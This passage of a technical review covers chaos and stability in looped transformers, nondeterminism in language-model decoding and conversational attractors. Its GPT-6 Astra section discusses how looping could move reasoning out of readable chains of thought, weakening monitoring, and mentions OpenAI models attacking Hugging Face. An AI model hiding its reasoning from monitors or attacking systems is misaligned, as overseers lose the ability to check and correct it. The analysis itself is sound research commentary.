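Lai and colleagues attribute the patterns to transient chaos, chaotic wandering that ends when the trajectory reaches an attractor. The Lyapunov exponent is a poor test for this because it is a long-run average, so it is negative for any trajectory that settles at a firmly attracting fixed point. Lai and colleagues instead used the fast Lyapunov indicator, which was first developed to study asteroid orbits. After every loop, they compared the decoded answer from each starting point with the answers from neighbouring starting points, and they recorded the largest difference across all loops. The indicator is therefore high even when neighbours end at the same answer, if their answers differed widely along the way.

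The indicator was high at the borders between starting points that take different routes to the solution. Across puzzles, it was higher when the decoded answer changed more often along the way.

The routes separate at saddle points. Suppose that near a saddle, a state's distance from the line leading into it grows by half with each loop. A state that arrives at a distance of 0.1 takes about 6 loops to get 1 unit away, while one that arrives at 0.001 takes about 17. Two states on opposite sides of the line leave in opposite directions, and each may then pass near other saddles. A single saddle would produce one ridge on the map of settling times, but many saddles can separate neighbouring starts repeatedly. Lai and colleagues compare this to Plinko, a game in which a disc bounces down through rows of pegs.

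Decoding the states near saddles gave nearly correct answers, such as Sudoku grids with repeated digits and maze routes into dead ends. Starting states that led quickly to the solution took direct paths, while slower ones passed near saddles first.

### Solving and chaos appear together

To see how the saddles arise, Lai and colleagues trained a small looped transformer to solve eight linear equations with eight unknowns, modulo 3. Only the remainder after division by 3 counts, so each unknown is 0, 1 or 2, and there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible answers.

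Early in training, the model had many stable fixed points, and most were wrong answers. The state moved smoothly to a nearby fixed point, and the settling times formed no fractal pattern. At about training step 150,000, a bifurcation turned the wrong answers into saddles. The share of correct solutions, the basin entropy and the number of unstable directions all rose abruptly. The state could now escape from wrong answers, but they still slowed it down, and the settling times still showed the outlines of their former basins.

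The instability came from the harder part of each problem. Some unknowns follow by direct substitution. For example, 2x = 1 gives x = 2, because 4 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. Others require combining equations. Subtracting x + y = 0 from x + 2y = 1 gives y = 1, and then x = 2. Lai and colleagues calculated Lyapunov exponents for both kinds of unknown over a limited number of loops. All the exponents were negative before the bifurcation. Afterwards, only the unknowns that required combining equations had positive exponents.

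### Movement after the answer is final

A looped model's state can keep moving after its decoded answer has stopped changing. Movahedi and colleagues found that on some puzzles their model oscillated around a fixed point without settling, which is a problem for a model that stops only when its state is nearly still. They solved it with damping, which moves the state only part of the way to its next value:

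new state = η·f(state) + (1−η)·state

If one loop multiplies a small error by −1.05, the error changes sign and grows each time. Damping with η = 0.5 changes the factor to −0.025, so the error almost vanishes in one loop. Movahedi and colleagues proved that a small enough η makes nearby states converge if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian at the fixed point has a real part below 1. Over three runs each, accuracy averaged 90.3% with damping and 87.2% without it, a gap only slightly larger than the variation between runs.

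*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) uses a similar update in a simplified version of TRM, with rates ranging from 1 down to 1/49 across the state. The simplified model's solve rate on Sudoku-Extreme was 3.8 percentage points higher than TRM's, and its accuracy, unlike TRM's, did not collapse late in training.

Damping lengthens the delay at a typical saddle rather than removing it. If a small distance from the saddle grows by a factor of 1.05 per loop, setting η to 0.5 reduces that factor to 1.025, so the state takes about twice as many loops to escape.

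Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, traced much of the late movement to a single slow oscillation. In Movahedi and colleagues' model it reverses direction with almost every loop, and in HRM it is a slow spiral. It drives the rest of the state, so the whole state settles only as fast as the oscillation shrinks. For example, if the oscillation shrinks by 2% per loop and the error in the rest of the state would shrink by 4% without it, reducing the error a thousandfold takes about 342 loops instead of 169. Park and Rusch removed the oscillation once, close to the solution, and let the model continue. It settled sooner, by about as much as they had calculated, and gave the same answer.

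When Park and Rusch halved the oscillation in every loop, starting before the answer had stabilised, accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points, although the uncertainty was large (0.6 to 13.1 points). Starting after the answer had stabilised made no difference.

They then designed a model, QRR, in which certain rotations of the state cannot affect the answer, and the stopping rule ignores those rotations. On Sudoku-Extreme, QRR stopped after a median of 27 loops, compared with 122 for Movahedi and colleagues' model. When it stopped, its answer was wrong 0.1% of the time, compared with 8.9% for the other model.

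This research contradicts Lai and colleagues less than its title might suggest. They stopped counting loops once the decoded answer was final, so later movement did not affect their settling times. QRR's stopping times also still vary widely. The slowest 5% of puzzles took at least 865 loops, which is 32 times the median, compared with 31 times for the older model. About 2% of puzzles were still running after 35,000 loops. QRR is faster overall, but it is still hard to predict how many loops a particular puzzle will need.

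### Are the delays inevitable?

Lai and colleagues found that slow problems and intricate maps go together in several kinds of small looped model. They call reasoning slowdowns "an inevitable consequence of problem hardness", but these correlations do not show that every possible model must behave this way, and the largest model in the study had only 140 million parameters.

Lai and colleagues' own training experiment is evidence against the strong claim. Gaussian elimination, the standard method of combining equations, solves any system of eight linear equations within a fixed number of steps. Other fast methods always find the shortest path through a maze. The chaos in these tasks therefore comes from the method the model learned, and the researchers acknowledge that the patterns probably depend on that method. For Sudoku, however, nobody knows a method that stays fast on every puzzle as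 the grid gets larger. Some long runs may therefore be unavoidable, but a long run isn't necessarily sensitive to its starting state.

The evidence that the answer is more reliable than the timing also has limits. Lai and colleagues excluded slices in which fewer than 90% of starts reached the model's final answer or more than 1% hit the loop limit, so they selected for agreement between starts. The agreed answer could still be wrong. Huang and colleagues' gain from using 128 starts suggests that the answer depends on the start for some puzzles. Settling times could also vary more in some models than in others, because the limit was 24 loops for Equilibrium Reasoners and 1,000 for the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model on Sudoku.

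For the problems that met these conditions, almost any starting point leads to the same answer, but a tiny change in the starting point can greatly change how long the model takes to reach it. Fixing the number of loops makes the running time predictable, but the model may stop before it reaches the answer. Letting the model decide when to stop usually takes much less computation. On a smaller Sudoku test with a limit of 1,024 rounds, Huang and colleagues' model used an average of 59 when it could stop early, and its accuracy fell only from 96.1% to 95.3%.

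The uneven timing can be useful. Glass and colleagues describe a system that runs several models on the same puzzle and takes the answer from the first one to stop. It solved 97% of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme.

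## Looped language models, from open research models to GPT-6 Astra

The looped models that solve Sudoku have a few million parameters, and their developers train them separately for each kind of puzzle. Looped language models can have billions of parameters and must predict any kind of text. Developers like the design because repeating a block of layers adds computation without adding weights to store. But repetition makes these models harder to train, and several groups have used dynamical systems theory to find out why.

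### A transformer with a loop in the middle

Most looped language models have three parts. Input layers turn the text into a list of numbers, e, for each token. A middle block then runs several times and updates a state, h. Output layers turn the final state into a probability for each possible next token:

e = input layers(text)

h(t+1) = block(h(t), e), repeated T times

probabilities = output layers(h(T))

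The state usually starts as random numbers. The block receives e again on every pass, which researchers call input injection. A model with six input layers, six repeated layers and six output layers stores 18 layers, but it runs 60 layers per token when the repeated layers loop eight times.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained one of the first large open models of this kind, Huginn-0125, with 3.5 billion parameters. Their first two attempts failed. In the first, the state became almost identical for every token, because each pass mixes information between tokens and the loop repeated the mixing until the differences were gone. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous pass. Its predictions were equally good with 1 loop and with 32, so it had in effect become a feedforward network. The third attempt,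 which succeeded, used a lower learning rate and more normalization, which rescales a list of numbers to a standard size.

In the finished model, the state for most tokens settled at a fixed point. For a few tokens it kept circling, which the group called an orbit, or drifted steadily in one direction. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often tokens fail to settle by running Huginn for 128 loops on the test questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Only about 0.02% of tokens failed to settle. The share rose to 0.14% when a long description of the model's persona came before each question, and 2.8% of the questions then contained at least one such token. Meaningless padding of the same length gave 0.05%, so length was not the only cause. Blayney and colleagues set the detection thresholds by eye,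 so the exact percentages are uncertain, but unsettled tokens were also rare with other settings.

### Why the state explodes during training

Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, explained many failed training runs by splitting the block's update into three parts:

h(t+1) = A·h(t) + B·e + R(h(t), e)

The matrix A determines how much of the old state the block keeps, B determines how the input enters, and R contains everything nonlinear. If we ignore R, let the state be a single number that starts at 0, and set B·e to 1, only A matters:

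| A | State after 8 loops | State after 64 loops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.7 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 8 | 64 |
| 1.1 | 11.4 | about 4,450 |

Some earlier models added e to the state, which corresponds to the row with A = 1. Others, including Huginn, joined h and e into one list and multiplied it by a learned matrix. Training can then produce any A, including one whose spectral radius is above 1. Prairie and colleagues found that in models of this second kind, the spectral radius of A reached 1 or more in the runs that diverged and stayed below 1 in the runs that converged.

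Their own model, Parcae, makes an A of 1 or more impossible. Each number in the state has its own factor a, which the program calculates from two learned numbers, v and a positive Δ:

a = exp(−Δ·exp(v))

An exponential is always positive, so the outer exponent is always negative, and a stays between 0 and 1 however much an update changes v. With Δ = 1, a is 0.37 when v = 0 and 0.95 when v = −3.

The group tried five learning rates between 0.0002 and 0.001. The unconstrained model converged only at the lowest rate, a version that normalized the state converged at the lowest two, and Parcae converged at all five.

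Two other changes made training smoother. Normalizing e prevented sudden jumps in the loss late in training. The group also drew a separate random number of loops for each text in a training batch, where earlier work had used one number for many texts at once. This improved the model's predictions after few loops, as measured by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Without separate draws, a model with 140 million parameters had a perplexity of about 20 after eight loops but about 8,000 after one. Separate draws lowered the perplexity after one loop to about 29.

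Parcae's perplexity was up to 6.3% lower than that of the earlier looped design. It also did better than ordinary transformers with the same number of parameters and the same training data:

| Parameters | Perplexity, transformer | Perplexity, Parcae | Benchmark score, transformer | Benchmark score, Parcae |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 21.48 | 19.06 | 13.00 | 14.04 |
| 370 million | 15.79 | 14.49 | 17.46 | 20.00 |
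| 770 million | 13.08 | 12.49 | 22.42 | 25.07 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.95 | 11.42 | 25.45 | 28.44 |

On the benchmark, the Parcae model with 770 million parameters nearly matched a transformer with 1.3 billion. But the comparison favours Parcae, because looping eight times through the middle third of its layers takes about 3.3 times as many layer passes per token as running each layer once. When the group held training computation fixed, looping helped only with larger budgets. At 370 million parameters and the smallest budget, the looped model scored 15.2 and the version without loops scored 16.8. At the largest budget, they scored 20.1 and 18.1.

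The average effect of extra loops turned out to be easy to predict. The loss after T loops follows a simple curve,

L(T) = L_∞ + Z·e^(−z·T),

where L_∞, Z and z are constants. A version of this formula that also accounts for training predicted the loss of models left out of the fit to within about 1.3% on average. The curve flattens near the average number of loops used in training, so running Parcae for longer gains almost nothing. The formula describes an average over a large amount of text and cannot tell us how an extra loop will change the model's prediction for a particular token.

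### Why the block needs to see the input again

Suppose a loop starts from its input and never receives it again:

x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t)

The inputs 1 and 3 start 2 apart, but after 20 loops their states differ by only 0.000002. The halving that makes the fixed point at 0 stable also erases the input. Replacing 0.5 with 2 keeps the states distinct, but every nearby state then moves away from the fixed point and the loop never settles.

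*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) showed that the same dilemma applies to large networks without input injection. When the spectral radius at a fixed point is below 1, the effect of a small change in the input shrinks exponentially with the number of loops. When it is above 1, the fixed point is unstable and the state almost never reaches it. At exactly 1, the state converges very slowly, if at all, and gradients can explode.

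A nonlinear network can still retain some information about its input if it has several attractors, because the input can determine which one the state reaches. But Labovich proved that for almost all choices of weights, the fixed points of such a network are isolated. The weights alone therefore determine the possible end states, and the input can only select among them. Training has trouble improving this selection because the gradient with respect to the input vanishes as the state settles.

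Results from small looped transformers trained on chess, Sudoku and prefix sums, a task on strings of bits, fit this account. The prefix-sum models were trained on 32-bit strings and tested on 512-bit strings. Every version without input injection scored 0% on the longer strings, while the best versions with it solved the task. A longer string means a larger state with different fixed points, so what the network had learned about selecting among the old fixed points was of little use.

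Input injection removes the dilemma. The loop x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + u settles at 2u, so its end state is stable and still depends on the input u. For a larger network that settles at a stable fixed point with Jacobian J, the rule is

effect of input on end state = (I − J)⁻¹ · (effect of input in one pass)

In the example, J is 0.5 and the first factor is 2. If J were 0.99, the factor would be 100, so a loop close to instability can settle and still be very sensitive to its input.

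Labovich also found that normalizing the state after each pass helps keep the spectral radius below 1. The best models with this normalization beat the best ones without it by 13 percentage points on Sudoku and 4.5 on chess. But the theory covers only behavior near a fixed point. Even if a correct end state is stable, the model won't reach it from a starting state outside its basin of attraction.

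### Which language models settle

To see whether larger trained models settle, Blayney and colleagues ran four of them for 128 loops on 256 questions from GSM8K:

| Model | Input, repeated and output layers | Usual loops in training | Input injection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-0125 | 2, 4, 2 | 32 | Yes | Settles |
| Retrofitted Llama | 4, 6, 4 | 32 | Yes | Settles |
| Parcae, 770 million parameters | 6, 6, 6 | 8 | Yes | Settles |
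| Ouro, 1.4 billion parameters | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | No | Keeps drifting |

Retrofitted Llama began as an ordinary transformer, which its developers converted into a looped model after its original training.

A settled state still changes from layer to layer within each loop. If the state after the last layer is the same on every loop, the state after every other layer is too, because each layer receives the same numbers as before. The state therefore repeats a fixed cycle, with one step per layer. Blayney and colleagues also proved that each layer's attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on the others, stops changing as the state settles.

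The four models differ in many ways, so the group also tested networks with random weights. None of the designs was stable without input injection. Adding it stabilized most of them, but the design with Ouro's normalization arrangement remained unstable. Ouro's drift may therefore have more than one cause.

A more direct test used a version of Parcae with 140 million parameters, in which a single number ρ replaced the matrix A. The group trained copies with values of ρ from 0.25 to 1, using 8 loops on average and never more than 16. They then ran each copy for up to 128 loops. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing and perplexity rose once the model passed 16 loops. At the lower values, both stayed steady. Only ρ differed between the copies, so this is good evidence that instability can cause a model to fail beyond its trained number of loops.

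### Running Ouro for longer than in training

Ouro also shows the practical cost of drifting. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, tested it on five sets of maths problems. They then fine-tuned it on 400,000 more problems in two ways, once with ordinary training and once with a method called STARS. The average accuracies were:

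| Loops | Original Ouro | Ordinary fine-tuning | STARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64.52% | 65.25% | 66.90% |
| 4 | 67.41% | 70.46% | 74.18% |
| 8 | 55.09% | 52.97% | 65.55% |

Ouro's developers trained it with four loops. Doubling that number cost the original model 12 percentage points, and ordinary fine-tuning made the drop larger.

STARS adds a penalty for instability to the training loss. Calculating the full Jacobian of a language model is impractical, so STARS estimates how much one pass stretches a small disturbance. It applies the Jacobian to a random direction, rescales the result to length 1, applies the Jacobian again and penalizes the squared length of the final vector. STARS also varies the number of loops during training. It reduced the drop between four and eight loops to 8.6 points, but the model still did slightly worse with eight loops than with two.

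In a simpler experiment, Yang and colleagues trained looped models with a single repeated layer to add four-digit numbers. In designs that normalized only the input to each part of the layer, the state kept growing, and accuracy collapsed when the model ran for too long. Other designs normalized the state itself, which kept it bounded, but it settled at points that gave wrong answers. Extra input and output layers hardly changed either outcome.

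Yang and colleagues see this as a trade-off between stability and accuracy in existing designs. Labovich's theory suggests a narrower explanation, which is that the addition models did not receive their input again on each pass. Parcae does receive its input again on each pass, and its state settles while it still predicts well.

Input injection is not always necessary, though. With STARS and still no input injection, the addition model settled at a stable fixed point and stayed 100% accurate at every number of loops tested. This is consistent with Labovich's theorem, because a separate attractor could exist for each possible answer. The result suggests that training can sometimes build such attractors despite the vanishing gradients.

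### Bounded but not settled

Parcae's constraint applies only to A, but the nonlinear part R also depends on the state and can keep it moving. Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, worked out what the constraint does guarantee in a small model of similar design. Normalization inside the block keeps the size of R's output below some number M. If the largest factor in A is a, the state can never stay much larger than

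M/(1 − a)

With M = 1 and a = 0.9, this limit is 10. A fixed point must exist within the limit, but the state need not reach it.

Buehlmaier tested this with ten sets of random weights. After 20,000 loops, one of the ten networks was still moving with every factor set to 0.3, and two were still moving with every factor set to 0.9. In a larger test with the factor at 0.9, 29% of the widest networks failed to settle.

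The networks that settled had a spectral radius below 1, but some were close to the limit. Buehlmaier calls the distance from 1 the spectral margin. At a factor of 0.3, the margin averaged 0.159, and at that value a small error takes about 13 loops to shrink tenfold. At a factor of 0.95, the margin averaged 0.012, and the same reduction takes about 190 loops. A disturbance could also grow before it faded. At a factor of 0.3, a single pass could enlarge the worst disturbance 1.88 times on average.

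These results conflict with a stronger claim in *Looped World Models* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses Parcae's constraint in a model that predicts how an environment will change, and describes the model's state transitions as "provably stable". According to Buehlmaier's analysis, the constraint guarantees only that the state stays bounded, not that it settles or that small errors fade.

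This is compatible with Blayney and colleagues' finding that the trained Parcae settles. Buehlmaier's networks that did not settle were tiny, had random weights and used a different kind of normalization. Training may favour weights that make the state settle, but tests on 256 questions cannot rule out an input that keeps it moving.

There is also disagreement about how much settling helps. In Blayney and colleagues' experiments, models that settled kept working when they ran for longer. Buehlmaier trained a small model that settled and lost the answer. Its task was to copy a symbol from the start of a sequence to the end, moving it about one position per loop, and it always trained with exactly eight loops. For the longest distance, these were the results:

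| Loops | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8 | 100% |
| 9 | 89% |
| 10 | 42% |
| 12 or more | about 7%, the level of guessing |

Training had made the fixed point more stable, lowering its spectral radius from 0.84 to 0.72. But the output layers could decode the correct symbol only while the state was still moving toward the fixed point, so checking stability alone would not have revealed the problem.

The difference probably comes from training. Blayney and colleagues trained their test models with varying numbers of loops, so a good prediction had to stay good after more loops. When Buehlmaier varied the number between 7 and 16, the copying model was accurate across most of that range and got worse outside it. Stability keeps extra loops from destroying the model's state, but the model must still be trained to keep a useful answer in that state.

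Even when a model settles on a good answer, the number of loops it takes may be unpredictable, as the fractal basins in smaller looped models show.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, another name for looping, in its forthcoming model GPT-6 Astra. The report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development, according to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026). The report caused alarm because looping might affect the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes out before it answers.

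Developers read the chain of thought, often with the help of another AI model, to catch unintended behaviour. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it has to write the next token, so it must do much of its reasoning in text. More loops allow more computation between tokens, so a looped model could leave more of its reasoning out of the text. Researchers call this unreadable internal reasoning "neuralese".

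Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", but he did not deny that the model uses recurrence. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later. In the meantime, Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, treated the architecture as a rumour and questioned whether looping had anything to do with hidden reasoning.

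OpenAI has not published GPT-4's design, so the numbers in this example are made up. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, the factor of two would let Astra run at most 200 in a row for each token. With 40 input layers and 40 output layers, Astra could run a 30-layer block up to four times. It would still have to write down most of a long argument, which was Pachocki's point.

The limit also matters for stability, although Pachocki did not mention stability. A looped model with a fixed maximum depth has the same kind of limit on error growth as a feedforward network. If each layer could enlarge a difference by at most 5%, doubling the depth would square the maximum growth, from about 130-fold at 100 layers to about 17,000-fold at 200.

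Many critics were not reassured. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the move "potentially reckless" and pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out how OpenAI models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July. Several experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and using more loops, which could make the reasoning of later models completely opaque.

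### What OpenAI disclosed about monitoring

OpenAI published its safety documents for Astra on September 3. The company acknowledged that monitors can follow the model's chain of thought substantially less well than they could with GPT-5.6, as eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes preserving this ability as a core goal of its research. The company also said it would not accept further decline beyond a certain limit, but did not define the limit, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. On September 9, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that a lack of observed failures does not prove the model is reliable in every setting.

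These disclosures confirm that Astra is harder to monitor, but they don't show that looping is the reason. Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the decline to models becoming more intelligent, not to "architecture changes". Pachocki also expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Their explanation is plausible, because a more capable model can solve more problems without writing anything down, whether or not it has loops. *Astra is hard to monitor* notes that Astra is much better than its predecessor at working without a chain of thought, and calls this alarming whatever the cause.

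If the newer of two models is both more capable and built differently, a drop in monitorability doesn't show which of these explanations is right. A fair test would compare models of similar ability that differ only in how much they loop.

### Hard to read or hard to predict

The dispute about Astra concerns reasoning that people cannot read, which is a different problem from unstable dynamics. Retrofitted Llama's internal state is a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning, yet it settles quickly and reliably. By contrast, nobody can forecast the tent map for long, even though its state is a single number that anyone can read. An ordinary transformer's internal state is also hard to read, although each pass goes through a fixed number of layers.

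Monitoring tests measure how much a reader can learn from the text a model writes. They do not show whether its internal state settles, how fast a small disturbance grows, or what happens when the model runs for more loops than it did in training. To find out, researchers would need to record the state after each loop and rerun the model from slightly different states, as they have done with Huginn, Ouro and Parcae.

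Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have published such measurements for Astra. They would be difficult to make without the company's help, because outsiders cannot inspect the model's weights or internal state. If Astra's behaviour were sensitive to small changes in a prompt, that alone would not show that the loop was responsible, since feedforward models can be sensitive too.

The open models are a poor guide to what such measurements would show. Only three of the four that Blayney and colleagues tested settle, and the outcome depends on details such as input injection and normalization, which OpenAI has not disclosed for Astra. The effect of an unstable loop also depends on how many times it runs. Ouro drifts, but it performs best at the four loops used in its training, and its accuracy falls only when it runs for longer. If Astra always runs for a small number of loops that it also used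 in training, even an unstable loop might do little harm.

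## Feedforward models fed their own output

Every language model that writes more than one token is part of a loop, including GPT-6 Astra, whatever its architecture. An ordinary transformer has no feedback within a single pass, but each token it produces becomes part of the input to the next pass.

### A loop through text

At each step the model gives every possible next token a score, z. The program around it converts the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature, then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If only two tokens are possible and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 73% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5. At T = 0, the program always picks the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

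When a model is fed its own output, only the chosen token returns at the next step, whereas a loop through internal states returns every digit of the state. Suppose the leading token has a probability of 60.00% in one run and 60.01% in another. Greedy decoding picks the same token both times, so the model receives the same input next. A transformer also keeps some internal numbers for earlier tokens, but each layer reads only what the layer below it produced. A small difference can therefore pass through no more layers than the model has, unless it changes a token.

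Once a token changes, the difference is no longer small, because every later pass through the model receives different text. Spiking networks with stable chaos behave similarly, since tiny disturbances fade but a single missing spike alters all the activity that follows.

This loop's memory is text that anyone can read. Farid notes that the state is the entire text so far, so it grows with every token and never returns to an earlier value. Researchers who describe loops or attractors in generated text mean that the most recent tokens repeat.

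Above temperature zero, the program picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so two answers to the same prompt will usually differ. Because the random picks alone can cause this, it isn't evidence of sensitivity to small differences. To look for sensitivity, researchers first remove the randomness by setting the temperature to zero.

### One rounding error, another answer

In theory, greedy decoding gives the same answer to the same prompt every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test of this with Qwen3-235B, a large open model. The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

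The cause is rounding, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

The answer to one user's prompt can depend on how many other people are using the server. The server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and its software chooses the order of additions partly by the size of the batch. Many engineers had blamed varying answers on the parallel processors in graphics chips (GPUs), which might finish their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab showed that this is not the main cause, because the same calculation on the same data gives identical results on a GPU every time.

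The company rewrote the relevant operations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. Developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, have adopted the approach, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

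How much a rounding error matters depends on the number format and the length of the answer. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. They compared BF16, a common 16-bit format with about two to three significant decimal digits, with the more precise 32-bit format FP32. On the problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the standard deviations across the 12 set-ups were:

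| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Answer length, BF16 | Answer length, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 points | 0 | 9,190 tokens | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 points | 0 | 9,349 tokens | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 points | 0 | 211 tokens | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 points | 0 | 119 tokens | 0 |

On other tests FP32 left a little variation, up to 0.37 points of accuracy on a set of easy coding problems.

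The two DeepSeek models write long chains of thought before they answer, which gives rounding more chances to flip a token and an early difference more time to spread. Suppose one token in 1,000 is close enough to a tie for rounding to change it. The chance that no token flips is then 74% for an output of 300 tokens, but about 1 in 22,000 for an output of 10,000 tokens.

A very small numerical difference can flip a model's choice of word. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another run "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The ratio in the first run is 1.133, or e^0.125, which means the two words' scores differed by about 0.125. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly that far apart. If the score for "know" was in that range, a single rounding step was enough to produce the near-tie.

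The number format alone can also change the answer. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du and Khan (2026) compared BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format, on identical hardware. Across six models and three benchmarks, 49% to 100% of prompts produced different outputs. They reduced the problem by recalculating the final scores in FP32 whenever the top two were close. On one type of GPU, this raised the share of identical answers by 22 to 36 percentage points, but the benefit disappeared at batch sizes of 8 or more, when most of the error came from earlier layers. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) examines another remedy, training the model to keep its top two scores further apart.

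Rounding can also disrupt reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on answers it generated itself. The software that generates the answers and the software that updates the weights usually round differently. In one Thinking Machines Lab experiment, the model's reward collapsed partway through training. Training went smoothly when both programs produced identical numbers, or when a correction term accounted for the difference.

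Fixing the order of additions removes the disturbance but leaves the model just as sensitive to other small changes, such as a reworded prompt. Two outputs can also differ in wording without disagreeing. For example, one might say "Queens" and the other "New York City", but Queens is part of New York City.

### Text that repeats itself

The loop through text can also get stuck. At low temperatures, a language model may write the same phrase over and over, because each repetition in the text makes another one more likely.

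Farid measured how such loops end in two families of small open models, GPT-2 and Pythia. Let Δ be the gap between the score of the token that continues the loop and the score of its best competitor. The chance of leaving the loop at any one token is then roughly e^(−Δ/T). Over N tokens we can expect about N·e^(−Δ/T) escapes, and setting this to 1 gives the temperature needed to get out:

T ≈ Δ / ln N

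With a gap of 7, for example, a model needs a temperature of about 1.5 to escape within 100 tokens, but only 0.76 to escape within 10,000. In the experiments, the gap widened as the phrase repeated and then levelled off, and larger models needed a higher temperature to leave the same kind of loop. Because the gap stops growing, a model at any temperature above zero will escape if it writes for long enough, so the loop is not a permanent attractor.

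Raising the temperature too far makes the text incoherent. GPT-2 and Pythia wrote coherent text only in a narrow band of temperatures, and for some prompts there was no such band. A small reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B, solved the most grade-school maths problems at its recommended temperature of 0.6. At lower temperatures, it kept returning to the same step until it ran out of tokens.

Farid also tried raising the temperature when a loop began, deleting the text back to the loop's start, and adjusting the temperature continuously. All three methods removed exact repetition, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature. Farid's explanation is that the text itself keeps the model trapped, while these methods mostly change how the program picks tokens.

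### Two copies in conversation

Longer exchanges can converge on a subject without repeating exact words. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) describes conversations between two copies of the model, which were given prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other and used spiritual or poetic language, and by 30 turns most conversations were about themes such as cosmic unity.

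Anthropic counted words in 200 of these 30-turn conversations. "Consciousness" appeared in every one, about 96 times on average. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis. Anthropic called the end state a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it emerged without intentional training.

The 200 conversations began with similar open-ended prompts, so they show that the end state recurs but not how many other starting points lead to it. Automated safety tests gave some evidence that others do. Claude had a specific task or role in those tests, sometimes a harmful one, and about 13% of the interactions still reached the same state within 50 turns. Conversation length also matters. When the two copies could end the conversation, they did after about seven turns, usually before any spiritual language appeared.

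Later work found the same end state in models from other companies. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) used another model to sort each conversation into six phases, the last two of which correspond to spiritual bliss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and two Chinese models, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V4 Flash, reached those phases in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. The study also converted each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Conversations by the same model ended in a common region even when they began from different random seeds, though the regions of different models partly overlapped.

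Models can drift in different emotional directions. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) scored the tone of messages early and late in conversations. The average score for neutral tone rose from 0.71 to 0.86 for Nemotron and fell from 0.41 to 0.23 for Gemini Flash Lite.

The exact wording of these conversations is hard to predict, but someone who has seen the same model talk to itself before can predict their eventual subject fairly easily. Testing a single reply would not reveal that subject. To show that the end state is an attractor in the strict sense, researchers would also need to push a conversation onto another subject and see whether it returns.

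### When "chaotic" is the right word

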